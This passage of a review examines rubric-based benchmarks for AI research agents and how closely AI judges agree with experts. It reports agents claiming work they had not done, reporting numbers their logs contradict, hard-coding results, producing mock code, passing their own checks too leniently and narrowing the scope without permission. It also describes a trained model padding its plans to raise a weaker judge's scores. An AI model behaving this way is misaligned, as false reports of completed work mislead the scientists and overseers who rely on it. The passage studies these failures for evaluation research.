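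Most of the 71 failures are probably real, although faulty rubrics could in principle cause such a pattern, as faulty answer keys did in CORE-Bench. Wu and colleagues had an expert build a working reproduction for every task, and they checked that each rubric could distinguish successful from unsuccessful work. Comparing the 59% with PaperBench's 21% doesn't measure progress, because the papers, the amount of work and the rubrics all differ.

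### Averages and complete studies

An average score can be high even when an agent almost never completes a study. Suppose a rubric has n items of equal weight, and an agent passes each one with probability p. Its expected average is p, however long the rubric is. If the items are independent, the chance that it passes all of them is

P(all items) = pⁿ

If an agent passes each of 50 items independently with probability 0.95, its average score is 95%, but it passes every item in only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its runs. To pass all 50 in half its runs, it would need to pass each item 98.6% of the time. With 416 items, as in a typical PaperBench rubric, it would need to pass each one 99.8% of the time.

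The items in a real rubric depend on one another. If a program crashes, every item that relies on its output fails. An agent that passes every item in 95% of its runs and none in the rest averages 95% and completes 95% of its runs. Another agent could have the same average but never complete a run because it fails the same hard item every time. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent completes the work, and evaluators need to report both the average and the completion rate.

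The 90% threshold in PaperBenchX is much more lenient than requiring every item. The agent in the first example, with 50 independent items and p = 0.95, would score above 90% in about nine runs out of ten. GPT-6 Astra still passed the threshold on only 14% of the tasks, and low validation scores explain much of this. Of 930 attempts by all the agents, 304 scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, but only 53 of those passed the threshold. On a task about a device that couples light into a chip, for example, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution and 41.9% for validation.

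Two benchmarks from 2025 show how quickly scores can fall when an agent has to get everything right. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 tasks drawn from 51 AI papers. For each task, the agent gets a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the important scripts removed. It must design the experiment, write and run the missing code, and draw a conclusion.

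Kon and colleagues summarise the results as 20% to 35% on single aspects of the work and 0.5% on complete experiments that run. The first range combines the best figures of different agents. The agent that reached 0.5%, which used o3-mini, scored between 15% and 21% on each aspect:

| Requirement | Agent with o3-mini | Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 18.4% | 16.0% |
| Code | 20.3% | 35.0% |
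| Code runs | 15.0% | 33.2% |
| Conclusion | 21.0% | 13.4% |
| Design, code and conclusion all correct | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| All correct, and the code runs | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The 0.5% is about two of the 420 tasks on which Kon and colleagues ran that agent's code, so the difference between the two agents in the last row isn't meaningful. The rates don't show what agents can do today, because both models are old and the agents had at most 40 minutes per task.

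Kon and colleagues still have a good reason for combining the requirements. Some agents wrote plausible conclusions without having run a valid experiment, and others produced mock code that ran without errors. Both kinds of agent earned credit for an item that is worth little without the others.

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) includes two sets of 40 tasks in which agents carry out a small AI research project from start to finish. One task is to test whether prompts that work well for large language models also improve small ones at classification. The research questions are new, though a program generated the ideas from highly cited papers and people then selected and corrected them. The task description sets out the steps in detail, and a rubric checks whether the agent's report, code and other files show that it carried them out.

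The agent with the highest average, Asta Panda, completed 70.5% of the steps on the first set but did not complete all the steps of any task. Asta CodeScientist averaged 65.3% and completed two of the 40 tasks (5%). On the harder set, each agent completed one task. Bragg and colleagues point out that an agent with a 70% chance of passing each of ten steps would pass them all about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ = 0.028). That is roughly one task in 40. The results fit this calculation, but there are too few to show that the steps fail independently. A baseline called Faker averaged 39.2% on the first set and completed no tasks, so a score near 40% is not evidence that an agent can finish a project.

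If an agent must pass every item, a trivial omission counts as much as a wrong conclusion. One remedy is to give other marks only if the agent passes a few essential items. Another is to set a threshold, as Wu and colleagues did, although an agent can pass a 90% threshold and still miss an essential item that has a small weight.

### Open questions about real data

Rubrics can also score work that doesn't follow the original study step by step. *HeurekaBench* has 50 open-ended questions about gene activity in single cells, such as how the activity of certain immune signals changes in ageing muscle. The agent gets the data and chooses its own analysis. An AI judge breaks the agent's answer and the published finding into separate facts, such as a condition, a trend or a conclusion, and compares them.

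The judge gives a mark from 1 to 5. An answer gets a 5 only if it contains every fact in the published finding and contradicts none of them. Extra findings that don't conflict with it don't lower the mark, which is sensible because a dataset may support more conclusions than its authors reported. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 2.58, about 40% of the way from the lowest mark to the highest. The judge reads only the final answer, so the agent gets no credit for a sound analysis that ends in a wrong conclusion.

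*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives much more weight to the analysis. It was released in November 2026 and has 98 tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Experts wrote the tasks and rubrics, using data from published studies or their own unpublished projects. Only 15% of the 647 proposed tasks passed the checks for scientific validity, realism and reliable grading.

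One task concerns ruthenium oxide, a catalyst used in splitting water. Some forms of it last far longer than others, and the agent has to decide which of five explanations best fits a large collection of measurements. The rubric gives 100 points:

| Part of the work | Points |
|---|---|
| Checking that the data are complete | 20 |
| Calculating specified quantities correctly | 30 |
| Comparing the explanations and choosing one | 25 |
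| Report and chain of reasoning | 20 |
| File list, file formats and summary figure | 5 |

Choosing the expected explanation earns only 5 of the 25 points for comparison, so an agent could choose a different one and still score above 90. The low weight is reasonable in one way, since an agent that guessed would be right one time in five. The rubric also gives 2 points for caution, which an answer key can't do. An agent earns them by presenting its conclusion as the best of the five explanations rather than as proof that no other mechanism is involved.

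Some of the other points are harder to justify. Confirming that 117 files match their recorded checksums earns 5 points, as many as reaching the expected conclusion. Another 12 points depend on giving at least 12 connected steps of reasoning that cover a list of topics. A scientist who made the same case in eight steps could lose points. A high score on this task shows that an agent worked thoroughly and documented what it did, but not necessarily that it understood why the catalyst lasts.

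GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 effectively tied, averaging 57.4 and 57.3 across the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often checked whether their code had run and the right files existed, but not whether the results made scientific sense. In one task, the agent discovered that the raw mass-spectrometry files were missing and built a simulated analysis from other tables instead. It might have earned credit under a rubric that only required the output files to exist.

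### When the published study is the standard

A rubric based on a published study takes its question, and usually its hypothesis and much of its design, from that study. *NatureBench* (2026) points out that benchmarks built from papers mostly test whether agents can read, review, reproduce or rediscover known findings. Reproducing a study still takes judgement, because papers leave out details. In PaperBenchX, for example, agents have to choose numerical settings and decide whether a simulation has become stable enough to trust.

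An agent that uses its judgement to improve on the original design may lose marks. Kon and colleagues' analysis of failures includes irrelevant additions to the experimental design, such as an extra neural network that the original study didn't use. Many of these additions were probably unnecessary, but a grader that has only the original design to go by might not be able to tell them from a useful extra comparison. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by having experts define acceptable alternative methods in advance, but experts can't list methods that nobody has thought of yet.

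The original study may also be wrong. An agent that carefully repeated a flawed experiment and got a different result would fail the result items in PaperBench and lose marks in HeurekaBench for contradicting the published finding. Having experts reproduce the result first, as Wu and colleagues did, removes most such cases. But agents can then assume the claim is reproducible, as they can in CORE-Bench.

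Good rubrics take a lot of work. Each one in PaperBench took several weeks from the first reading of the paper to final approval, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write them well. This is a major reason the benchmark has only 20 papers. Wu and colleagues needed only about ten hours of expert work per task, partly because each task covered one experiment rather than a whole paper. Kon and colleagues had AI models extract most of the material for their 461 tasks and asked people only for a light check. This makes a larger benchmark possible, but errors in the rubrics are more likely to remain.

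Starace and colleagues estimated that testing o1 costs $400 per paper for a 12-hour attempt and another $66 for grading, or about $9,300 for all 20 papers. Such costs discourage repeated runs, which evaluators need to measure how often an agent completes a study.

The weights also add uncertainty, because experts can reasonably disagree about them. The agent in the example above scored 44%. The same work would score 38% if the two experiments had equal weight, and 58% if the main experiment kept its weight of 3 but all the items within each experiment counted equally. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing separate scores for code, execution and results, so that readers who care mainly about whether the findings hold up can look at the results score.

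## Rubrics for questions nobody has answered

Scientists can often say what a good answer must achieve before anyone has found one. Someone who wants a faster way to scan a material with X-rays, for example, can specify which existing methods a new one must beat, on which test problems, and by how much. Evaluators can turn these requirements into rubric items and score an agent's work without a published result to compare it with.

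*Into the Unknown*, a benchmark that Lee, Kim and colleagues released in October 2026, tests agents on 15 unpublished research directions. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed the directions as follow-ups to their own papers. An agent gets the original paper, code and data, and must carry out the follow-up and write it up as a new paper.

Some of the directions give the agent a number to improve, but about half are exploratory. For example, one asks how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, and another asks where a theory of how laser beams exchange energy in a plasma stops matching detailed simulations. On these tasks the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question, whereas in BixBench3 the designers made that decision.

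### Three conditions for a submission

Each scientist described a direction in two or three sentences and listed what a successful follow-up would need. Claude Opus 5 expanded this into a task description and draft rubrics, which the scientists then edited line by line, making 112 changes. The description specifies what the agent should keep from the original study, what it may change, what counts as success and which files to hand in. It also includes every condition in the rubrics, so agents know what the grader will check, unlike in PaperBench, where they never see the rubric.

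The agent submits a paper, the code behind it and the logs of its experiments. The grader then checks three conditions:

- Integrity means that a reader can trust the work. The items cover matters such as whether the numbers in the paper appear in the logs.
- Completeness means that the agent has handed in everything the task requires.
- Sufficiency means that the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

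For each condition, the grader calculates

p = items passed / items in the condition

Under strict grading, a submission meets a condition only if p = 1. A more lenient version requires p ≥ 0.9. The benchmark's main measure is validity, which requires a submission to meet all three conditions under strict grading.

The integrity check guards against invented results when there is no published result to compare them with. If an agent invents a result while reproducing a known study, the number will probably differ from the original. But if it reports that its new method needs half as many measurements as the old one, the grader has to compare the claim with the agent's own code and logs.

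GPT-6 Astra grades each submission four times, and an item passes only if it passes at least three of those times.

### Example: choosing the next measurement

One direction builds on a 2019 paper about automated X-ray experiments. An instrument measures a few points, and a statistical model uses them to estimate the values everywhere else and the uncertainty of each estimate. An acquisition strategy then uses these estimates to choose the next point to measure. The agent has to invent a strategy that needs fewer measurements than two existing strategies, SMART and gSMART, to reconstruct five artificial test functions.

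The draft description said the new strategy should win on a "vast majority" of the five functions. After the scientist's edits, the best outcome requires a substantial speedup on at least four. On each of these, the new strategy must match the error the older strategies reach with the full measurement budget while using at most half of it. Its error must also be at least one standard deviation below theirs for most of the budgets tested.

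Other edits corrected the science. The draft assumed that a software package already contained SMART and gSMART, but the agent would have to program both. The draft also required the same numerical settings for all five functions. The final version lets the settings vary as long as one procedure chooses them all. The integrity rubric has an item on whether the paper's account of this procedure matches the logs.

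Claude Opus 4.8 designed a strategy and compared it with SMART, gSMART, random measurement and a fixed grid. In its own analysis, it labelled the result on one function a regression. It reasoned that its strategy was no worse than SMART there and continued, although the task required it to beat gSMART as well. It later acknowledged that it had not achieved a twofold speedup on two or more functions, and described the work as "a real but modest advance".

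The submission failed all three conditions. It clearly failed on the science, because the agent was far from a substantial speedup on four functions. Another, trivial fault was that the agent ran its grid only once, although the task called for ten runs of each method with different random seeds. The grid involved no randomness, so nine more runs would have repeated the first. Lee and colleagues accept that this explains the choice, but still count it as a departure from the task.

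### No valid submissions

Nine agents each made one submission for each of the 15 papers. The agents had web access and no time limit. If an agent stopped before finishing, the software restarted it, for up to five rounds. The 135 submissions took about 1,943 hours, or 14 hours each on average.

None was valid. The table shows the four agents that came closest. The last three columns give the number of submissions out of 15. "Direction items" are the completeness and sufficiency items together.

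| Agent | Integrity items passed | Direction items passed | Met integrity (strict) | Met integrity (90%) | Met sufficiency (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The other five agents passed between 44% and 67% of the direction items, and none of their submissions reached 90% on integrity or sufficiency. Under strict grading, only one of the 135 submissions, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete. It also met the integrity condition, but no submission met the sufficiency condition.

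Altogether, 114 submissions failed on integrity, many for several reasons. In 90 of them, the paper didn't match the code. In 85, the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68, the agent claimed work it hadn't done. In 23, the agent had used test data while developing its method. In only two, the agent presented numbers written directly into the code as computed results.

Lee and colleagues call these 114 submissions "not honest", which is too strong for many of them. A submission fails on a single mismatch, which an agent can easily cause by changing its code after describing the method. Lee and colleagues are more careful in their notes on individual runs, writing in one that the record doesn't establish deception. Still, a false claim of completed work would mislead a scientist who relied on it, whatever the cause, so the integrity failures are a strong reason to check these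 papers before using them.

Newer models did much better on integrity. Claude Opus 5 passed 60% of the items and Opus 5.5 passed 90%. GPT-6 Astra's lead is harder to interpret because the same model did the grading and may have favoured work like its own.

On the direction rubrics, 128 submissions lacked adequate files or records, 120 departed from the required method or protocol, and 104 had weak analysis or explanations. Fewer (83) missed the scientific targets. The other 52 may have contained useful results, though each failed in some other way.

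### Self-checks that passed too easily

To find out how the runs went wrong, Lee and colleagues examined 64 traces for three kinds of behaviour they had chosen in advance. Claude Opus 5 proposed examples, and three of the researchers checked each one and discussed any disagreements.

The most common problem was lenient self-checking, which appeared in 58 traces. An agent would run a limited check and treat it as proof that it had met a broader requirement. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two resolutions, but the program that launched its experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that all the experiments had finished, using the launcher's list instead of the original plan. This program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. Later reviews relied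 on the same program, so the agent never noticed the missing runs.

In 34 traces, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of trying again. Opus 4.8 did this with the X-ray task. In 21 traces, the agent reduced the scope of the work without permission. For example, GLM-5.3 read that an image-processing experiment needed 64 filters but used 16 because it expected the full version to take too long. The task set no deadline.

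The audit can't show that these behaviours caused the failures, because every run in the benchmark failed and left no successful runs for comparison. One hint that they matter is that lenient self-checking appeared in all 52 traces from six of the agents, but in only six of the 12 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed more items than those six agents did. None of the 64 traces came from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the audit shows little about how the two strongest agents fail.

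More time did not clearly help. Lee and colleagues used Somers' D to measure how running time related to the share of direction items passed. The statistic is positive if longer runs tend to score higher and negative if they tend to score lower. It was −0.32 across agents working on the same paper, perhaps because some weak agents are slow, and −0.06 across papers attempted by the same agent, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.14. But harder papers may take longer, so neither figure shows what an agent would gain by working longer on the same paper.

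### Is zero too harsh?

The grading makes a score of zero more likely than the quality of the work alone would. A submission must pass every item, so one grading mistake can make it fail, and a two-two split among the four marks counts as a failure. In a test on 52 submissions, GPT-6 Astra made the same integrity decision all four times for only 86.5% of them.

On the main measure, a rubric item passes only if it gets the highest possible rating. One chemistry task is to reduce the number of random probes needed to train a model of how atoms interact. The scientist wanted a fivefold reduction to earn full credit and a twofold or threefold reduction to earn partial credit, but this measure counts the smaller reductions as failures.

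Many of the failures also come from missing paperwork. Some of the required paperwork has a scientific purpose. For example, a plan dated before the experiments shows that the agent did not choose its criteria after seeing the results. But an agent could do good research and still forget to save a required log.

There were also only 15 attempts, and an agent with a 10% chance of success on each task would fail all of them about one time in five (0.9¹⁵ = 0.21).

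Nobody has shown that a submission can pass these rubrics, which is perhaps the most serious doubt about them. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing a benchmark with a solver that already has the correct solution, but this is impossible when no solution exists. The faulty answer keys in CORE-Bench were found only after an agent began to get nearly everything right. These rubrics may contain similar faults, and some of the scientific targets may be impossible for anyone to meet.

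Even so, most of the failures are probably real. Completeness and sufficiency are separate conditions, so a missing file doesn't automatically make a submission insufficient, although some of the scientific items also depend on the logs. If GPT-6 Astra's work had been perfect, the grader would have wrongly failed about one direction item in six. The 90% threshold allows a few mistakes and an occasional partial success, yet GPT-6 Astra met the sufficiency condition on only 4 of 15 papers (26.7%).

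The scientists also reviewed anonymised papers by three of the agents and made 41 criticisms of how well the papers had met the research direction. The automatic grader agreed with all 41. Because this comparison starts from faults the scientists found, it supports the grader's criticisms but doesn't show how often the grader fails work that a scientist would accept.

Agents can sometimes meet a standard set by scientists. *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a benchmark built by a community of researchers, has 70 tasks from scientists' own workflows, and GPT-6 Astra solves 68.1% of them, according to a leaderboard on Snorkel AI's website. Lee and colleagues point out that the scientists who contributed the tasks had already run them, so each has a known solution and automatic tests. This score isn't on the same scale as the one from *Into the Unknown*, which also requires a full paper and its records.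 But the contrast fits the view that agents are much better at work that someone has already shown how to do.

The zero therefore hides how close the best agents sometimes come. More forgiving grading would probably still fail them on most of these tasks.

### Claims that the agent forms itself

A rubric can also leave the conclusion open. *TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a neutral research goal and a dataset from one of 40 published studies, without the study's findings or methods. The agent decides what to claim. The rubric measures how well the evidence supports each claim, whether or not the original researchers made it. A well-supported negative result can score as highly as a positive one.

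The same 29 items apply to every task, so nobody has to write a new rubric for each dataset. An AI judge gives each item 0, 0.5 or 1, and the weighted items add up to 100 points per claim. Yang and colleagues tested four scaffolds, all with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| What the items measure | Points | Share earned, by scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the evidence can be traced and supports the claim | 45 | 78–81% |
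| Whether the claim is new | 10 | 83–87% |
| Whether the agent says what would overturn the claim | 5 | 29–33% |
| Comparison with simpler or competing explanations | 15 | 11–16% |
| Whether the claim survives changes in data or method | 15 | 9–14% |
| Whether the claim holds on independent data | 10 | below 1% |

The agents documented their analyses well but rarely tested whether their conclusions could be wrong. In one task, curves showing how long electrons take to leave a molecule contain sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect. The spikes might instead come from the mathematical method used to fill the gaps between data points. An agent could check this by trying another method.

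The last row exaggerates the problem. Some datasets have no independent part to test on, and an agent working in one session can't fully prove that it set its criteria before looking at the new data.

The overall scores, between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, need care for a different reason. The formula is

task score = 0.6 × best claim + 0.2 × second-best claim + bonuses − penalty

One bonus gives up to 10 points for several claims that each score at least 40. Another gives up to 10 for matching the original study's findings, and the penalty takes off up to 10 for claims that the agent's own results contradict. Suppose an agent makes four claims that earn full marks for traceable evidence and novelty but none for testing. Each claim scores 55, so the task score is 0.8 × 55 + 10 = 54. An agent can therefore get close to 60 without testing any of its claims. The claims need not be important either,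 because a trivial relationship counts as new if nobody has reported it before.

Yang and colleagues conclude that scientific judgement, rather than coding, limits agents. The scores fit that conclusion, but they come from one run per task with a mid-level model whose reasoning mode was off. Nobody has yet compared the AI judge's marks with experts' marks. The agents also couldn't see the rubric, so they may have left out controls because nobody asked for them. Fable in EurekaBench similarly did better when it knew what to look for.

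*Into the Unknown* partly answers this objection. Its agents had the requirements in writing, yet 120 of 135 submissions departed from the method or protocol. The comparison is loose because those agents used different models on different tasks, but the result suggests that agents given a list of the necessary tests would still skip some.

### When the scientist chooses the question

In *Into the Unknown*, a scientist has already decided that a question is worth asking and what would count as an answer. This makes the results easier to interpret. If an agent picks its own question and writes a weak paper, the idea may have been poor, or the agent may have carried it out badly. If the direction is one a scientist would pursue, poor execution is much more likely to be the reason. But the score can't measure whether the agent would have found a good question by itself. Agents in *TruthInsightBench*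 have somewhat more freedom, though they still receive a goal and a dataset that the designers know contains something worth finding.

Conditions written in advance can also restrict the research too much. One direction in *Into the Unknown* starts from a model that represents plasma waves with a chain of quantum spins. The agent adds an interaction between the spins to see whether the model then reproduces more complicated plasma effects. The AI-written draft of the task required the agent to choose an effect before it began. The scientist objected that it wasn't clear which effects each kind of interaction could describe. In the revised task, the agent commits to an interaction and then works out which effects it describes.

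The agent is still not allowed to switch to another interaction after seeing the results. This rule stops it from trying many and reporting only the one that fit. But an agent that learns halfway through that a different interaction is far more promising risks failing by switching to it. Lee and colleagues accept that changing a project's scope can be reasonable in research, but they count it against an agent because they are testing whether it can carry out a given direction.

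A comparison with the scientists' reviews gives some idea of what the rubrics miss. The rubric items covered 94% of the weaknesses that the scientists would raise as reviewers, but only 75% of their criticisms about scientific quality and impact. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story", which is hard to turn into a rubric item. The comparison included only criticisms, so it didn't measure how often a rubric overlooks something good.

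*OpenProblemBench* (2026) relies less on question-specific conditions. It takes unresolved questions from theoretical mathematics and physics, favours those with a fairly clear way to check a proposed solution, and has several AI judges review each argument independently. An agent can therefore reach the answer by an unexpected route, but the benchmark leaves out many questions that have no such check. Kirgis and colleagues instead had researchers who had written unpublished papers read and grade the agents' work, so they could credit a good result that nobody had thought to put in a rubric.

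## AI judges and how far they agree with experts

Experts rarely have time to mark every rubric item for each new agent, so most rubric benchmarks use an AI judge. The judge's marks are useful only if experts would mostly agree with them. To check this, benchmark designers have people mark a sample of the same work, then compare their marks with the judge's.

### What a judge receives and returns

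The judge that Starace and colleagues built for PaperBench marks one item at a time. It receives the original paper, clarifications from the paper's authors, the item, some neighbouring items and part of the agent's submission. That part includes the source code but not the log of the rerun if the item is about code, and the log and output files but not the source code if it is about results. If the files are too long to read at once, the judge ranks them by relevance and reads only the top ten.

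The judge describes what a correct solution would look like, compares the files with that description, and gives a mark of 1 or 0 with reasons. Marking one submission with OpenAI's o3-mini uses about 50 million input tokens (fragments of words) and costs about $66.

This judge only reads, but some newer judges are agents that can use tools to check the work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 600 professional assignments, such as working out which bug fixes a team of chip designers needs. Its judge opens the submitted files, inspects the state of the software used by the agent being tested, and compares both with an expected outcome that the task's author wrote for each item.

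### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest way to validate an AI judge is to count how often it gives the same mark as the experts, but this agreement rate can be high even if the judge doesn't assess the work. If experts pass 90 of 100 items, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time.

F1 is a better measure. It combines precision, the share of items passed by the judge that the experts also passed, with recall, the share of items passed by the experts that the judge also passed:

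F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Evaluators can calculate a second F1 for failures in the same way. The average of the two, called macro F1, gives failures as much weight as passes even when failures are rare.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance directly:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the judge and the expert would agree if each kept its own pass rate but assigned marks at random. For the judge that passes everything, it is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is zero.

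A second judge might also pass 90 items but catch five of the ten that the experts failed. It would wrongly pass the other five and wrongly fail five good ones.

| | Judge that passes everything | Judge that catches half the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| F1 for passes | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| F1 for failures | 0 | 0.50 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.44 |

A judge that guesses gets a kappa of about 0 but a macro F1 of about 0.5, so a macro F1 of 0.72 is less impressive than it looks. If the judge and the experts pass the same share of items, kappa equals 2 × macro F1 − 1, which allows rough comparisons between studies that report only one of the two measures.

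### From single items to overall quality

To test their judge, Starace and colleagues created JudgeEval, a set of partial reproductions of five papers in which people had marked every rubric item. With o3-mini, the judge reached an F1 of 0.83 against the human marks, compared with 0.49 for random marks. With the larger model o1, it reached 0.84 but cost $830 per submission.

F1 varied widely by type of item, from 0.94 for items about results to 0.82 for items about whether code had run and 0.72 for items about whether code was correct. This order makes sense because checking a result mostly means comparing numbers in a file with numbers in the paper, while judging code without running it means predicting what it will do.

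Agents earned most of their credit on the code items, which the judge grades least reliably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main test, scored 35.4% on code, 1.8% on execution and 0.7% on results.

In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges on reports that commercial AI research assistants wrote after searching the web. The 101 questions cover subjects from business planning to history. Nine people marked 303 reports against rubrics with 2,593 items in total. On pass-or-fail marks, three AI judges agreed with the human marks at a macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76.

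When Sharma and colleagues added a third mark, "partially satisfied", agreement (macro F1) fell by almost 20 points, to between 0.53 and 0.57. They conclude that partial credit makes marking more ambiguous, which is probably right. But the drop looks larger than it is, because guessing among three marks gives a lower macro F1, about 0.33, than guessing between two.

Agreement also depended on how the rubric items were worded. Adding short examples to an item, such as the name of a relevant study, raised agreement by one to three points. Having a language model rewrite and expand the items lowered it by about 20 points, almost to the level of guessing. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the rewriting changed what the items meant. Other benchmarks that use AI-written rubrics may have the same problem unless experts edit them carefully.

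Experts don't always agree with each other, which limits how closely a judge can match them, and none of these figures measures that limit. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) measured agreement between experts on questions in law and finance. Two experts and several AI judges marked answers to 101 questions. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59, and the two best judges agreed with the experts at 0.60. On macro F1 the experts were slightly ahead, at 0.81 to 0.80. These judges therefore agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. The answers involved no experiments, though, and the designers had asked for items that most readers would mark the same way.

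Agreement was much lower when judges had to choose the better of two research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write plans for machine learning projects. For each of 100 research goals, three experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models. Three leading models then made the same comparisons using the same guidelines. Agreement between the models' majority view and the experts' majority view had a kappa of only 0.30.

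The experts may not have agreed with each other enough to give an AI judge much of a consensus to match. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. If each expert had voted independently with a 70% chance of preferring it, all three would have chosen it for about 34 of the 100 goals and rejected it for about three. The actual numbers were 31 and two. Ties may have affected these counts, but the results suggest that the experts shared a general preference for the trained model and agreed only weakly about which goals it had handled better.

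The table puts these results on a common scale. Values marked "about" come from the conversion above, which assumes that judges and experts passed similar shares of the work. For JudgeEval, the conversion also assumes that F1 is averaged over passes and failures.

| What the judge marked | Macro F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Items on reproducing a paper (JudgeEval) | 0.83 | about 0.66 |
| Items on law and finance answers (PRBench) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
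| Items on web research reports (ResearchRubrics) | 0.72–0.76 | about 0.43–0.52 |
| Which research plan is better (Goel and colleagues) | about 0.65 | 0.30 |

AI judges agree with experts more on narrow items than on overall quality. The studies used different models and different kinds of work, so the exact gaps mean little. The differences within JudgeEval are stronger evidence, because the same judge marked the same submissions. They also suggest that a narrow item is not enough to ensure high agreement, since the judge did much worse on items like "The code for this step is correct" than on items that can be decided by a number in a file.

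### Measurements from 2026

These studies used models that are now old. The judge in *Continual Learning Exam* uses DeepSeek V4 Flash and gave the same mark as people on 96.86% of a sample of items. This is raw agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would depend on how many items passed. If the judge and people had similar pass rates, kappa would be 0.94 if half the items passed and 0.67 if 95% did. Even 0.67 matches the best result from 2025. The newer model may partly explain the high agreement, but so may the judge's tools and the very specific items.

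Progress is less obvious on the harder question of whether a solution to a science or mathematics problem takes shortcuts. Ren and colleagues' panel of AI judges agreed with experts on this about 75% of the time, and its rates of missed shortcuts and false alarms imply a kappa of about 0.45. Deciding whether a step in an argument was a real derivation takes judgement, and even a better model couldn't do it just by comparing files.

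### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A judge that often makes mistakes on single items can still give a fairly accurate total. Suppose 17% of its marks are wrong, and it wrongly passes as many items as it wrongly fails. The errors then cancel on average, and what remains is random scatter:

standard error = √(share of wrong marks / number of items)

This is 9 percentage points with 20 independent items of equal weight, and 2 points with 416, the number in an average PaperBench rubric. Goel and colleagues similarly argue that their jury's verdicts are noisy for single plans but useful in aggregate.

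Even random errors don't always cancel. If an agent truly passes a share s of the items, and the judge wrongly passes a share a of the bad ones and wrongly fails a share b of the good ones, then on average

measured score = s × (1 − b) + (1 − s) × a

If a and b are both 17%, an agent that deserves 20% scores 30%, because it has far more bad items for the judge to pass by mistake than good ones to fail. An agent that deserves 60% scores 57%. The better agent still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 40 points to about 26. Adding more items makes these scores more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

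The ranking can change if a judge's errors favour one agent over another. Answer length is a common cause of such errors. In ResearchRubrics, longer reports from two of the three assistants tended to score higher (correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28), though partly because they covered more of the rubric's criteria. Goel and colleagues found that a model's plans grew much longer when they trained it to score well with a judge. They attributed this partly to judges' bias toward long answers, and capped the plans at 750 words.

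Another bias appeared during training, even with the cap. A copy of the original model scored the plans during training, and Goel and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, score them. Both judges' scores rose for about 120 steps, after which only the weaker judge's kept rising. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have raised the weaker judge's scores.

The weaker judge also rated the plans as increasingly cost-efficient, while the stronger judge rated them as less and less so. The experts' verdict fits the stronger judge's, because the experts preferred the trained model's plans overall but found them more feasible in only 36% of comparisons. Having the weaker judge mark thousands more plans would not have revealed the problem.

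Using several judges doesn't help if they share a weakness. For example, when Zhang and Li tested two judges with an outdated answer key, both favoured agents that had ignored the evidence.

Some benchmarks require every item to pass, so the judge's errors don't average out. An assignment in *Continual Learning Exam* has 26.9 items on average. If the judge wrongly failed 3.14% of good items, independently of each other, a perfect submission would pass only 42% of the time (0.9686^26.9). The judge must wrongly fail good items less often than that, because the strongest agent passed 79% of the first-level assignments on a single try. Still, to pass 95% of perfect submissions with 27 items, a judge must wrongly fail fewer than one good item in 500.

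### AI reviewers of whole papers

Reviewing a whole paper is about the broadest task an AI judge can be given. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI reviewers on papers that agents had written from start to finish. In its benchmark, ResearchArena, a single agent gets a topic in computer science, such as compiler optimisation or computer vision, then chooses a question, runs experiments and writes a paper. By contrast, an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, uses a scaffold with separate components to evaluate agents both stage by stage and on the whole process, across 201 open-ended tasks from machine learning workshops.

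Zhang and colleagues had three agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5), write 117 papers on 13 topics. The papers were then reviewed in two ways. First, Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the paper, scored each one from 0 to 10 on the scale used by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It also scored 200 papers that people had submitted to ICLR in 2025, half of them accepted and half rejected. Second, each of the three agents reviewed all 117 papers and could also read the code and logs and look up the references.

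| Who wrote the papers | Score from the paper alone | Score with code and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 |
| People (accepted by ICLR) | 5.59 | not tested |
| People (rejected by ICLR) | 5.34 | not tested |

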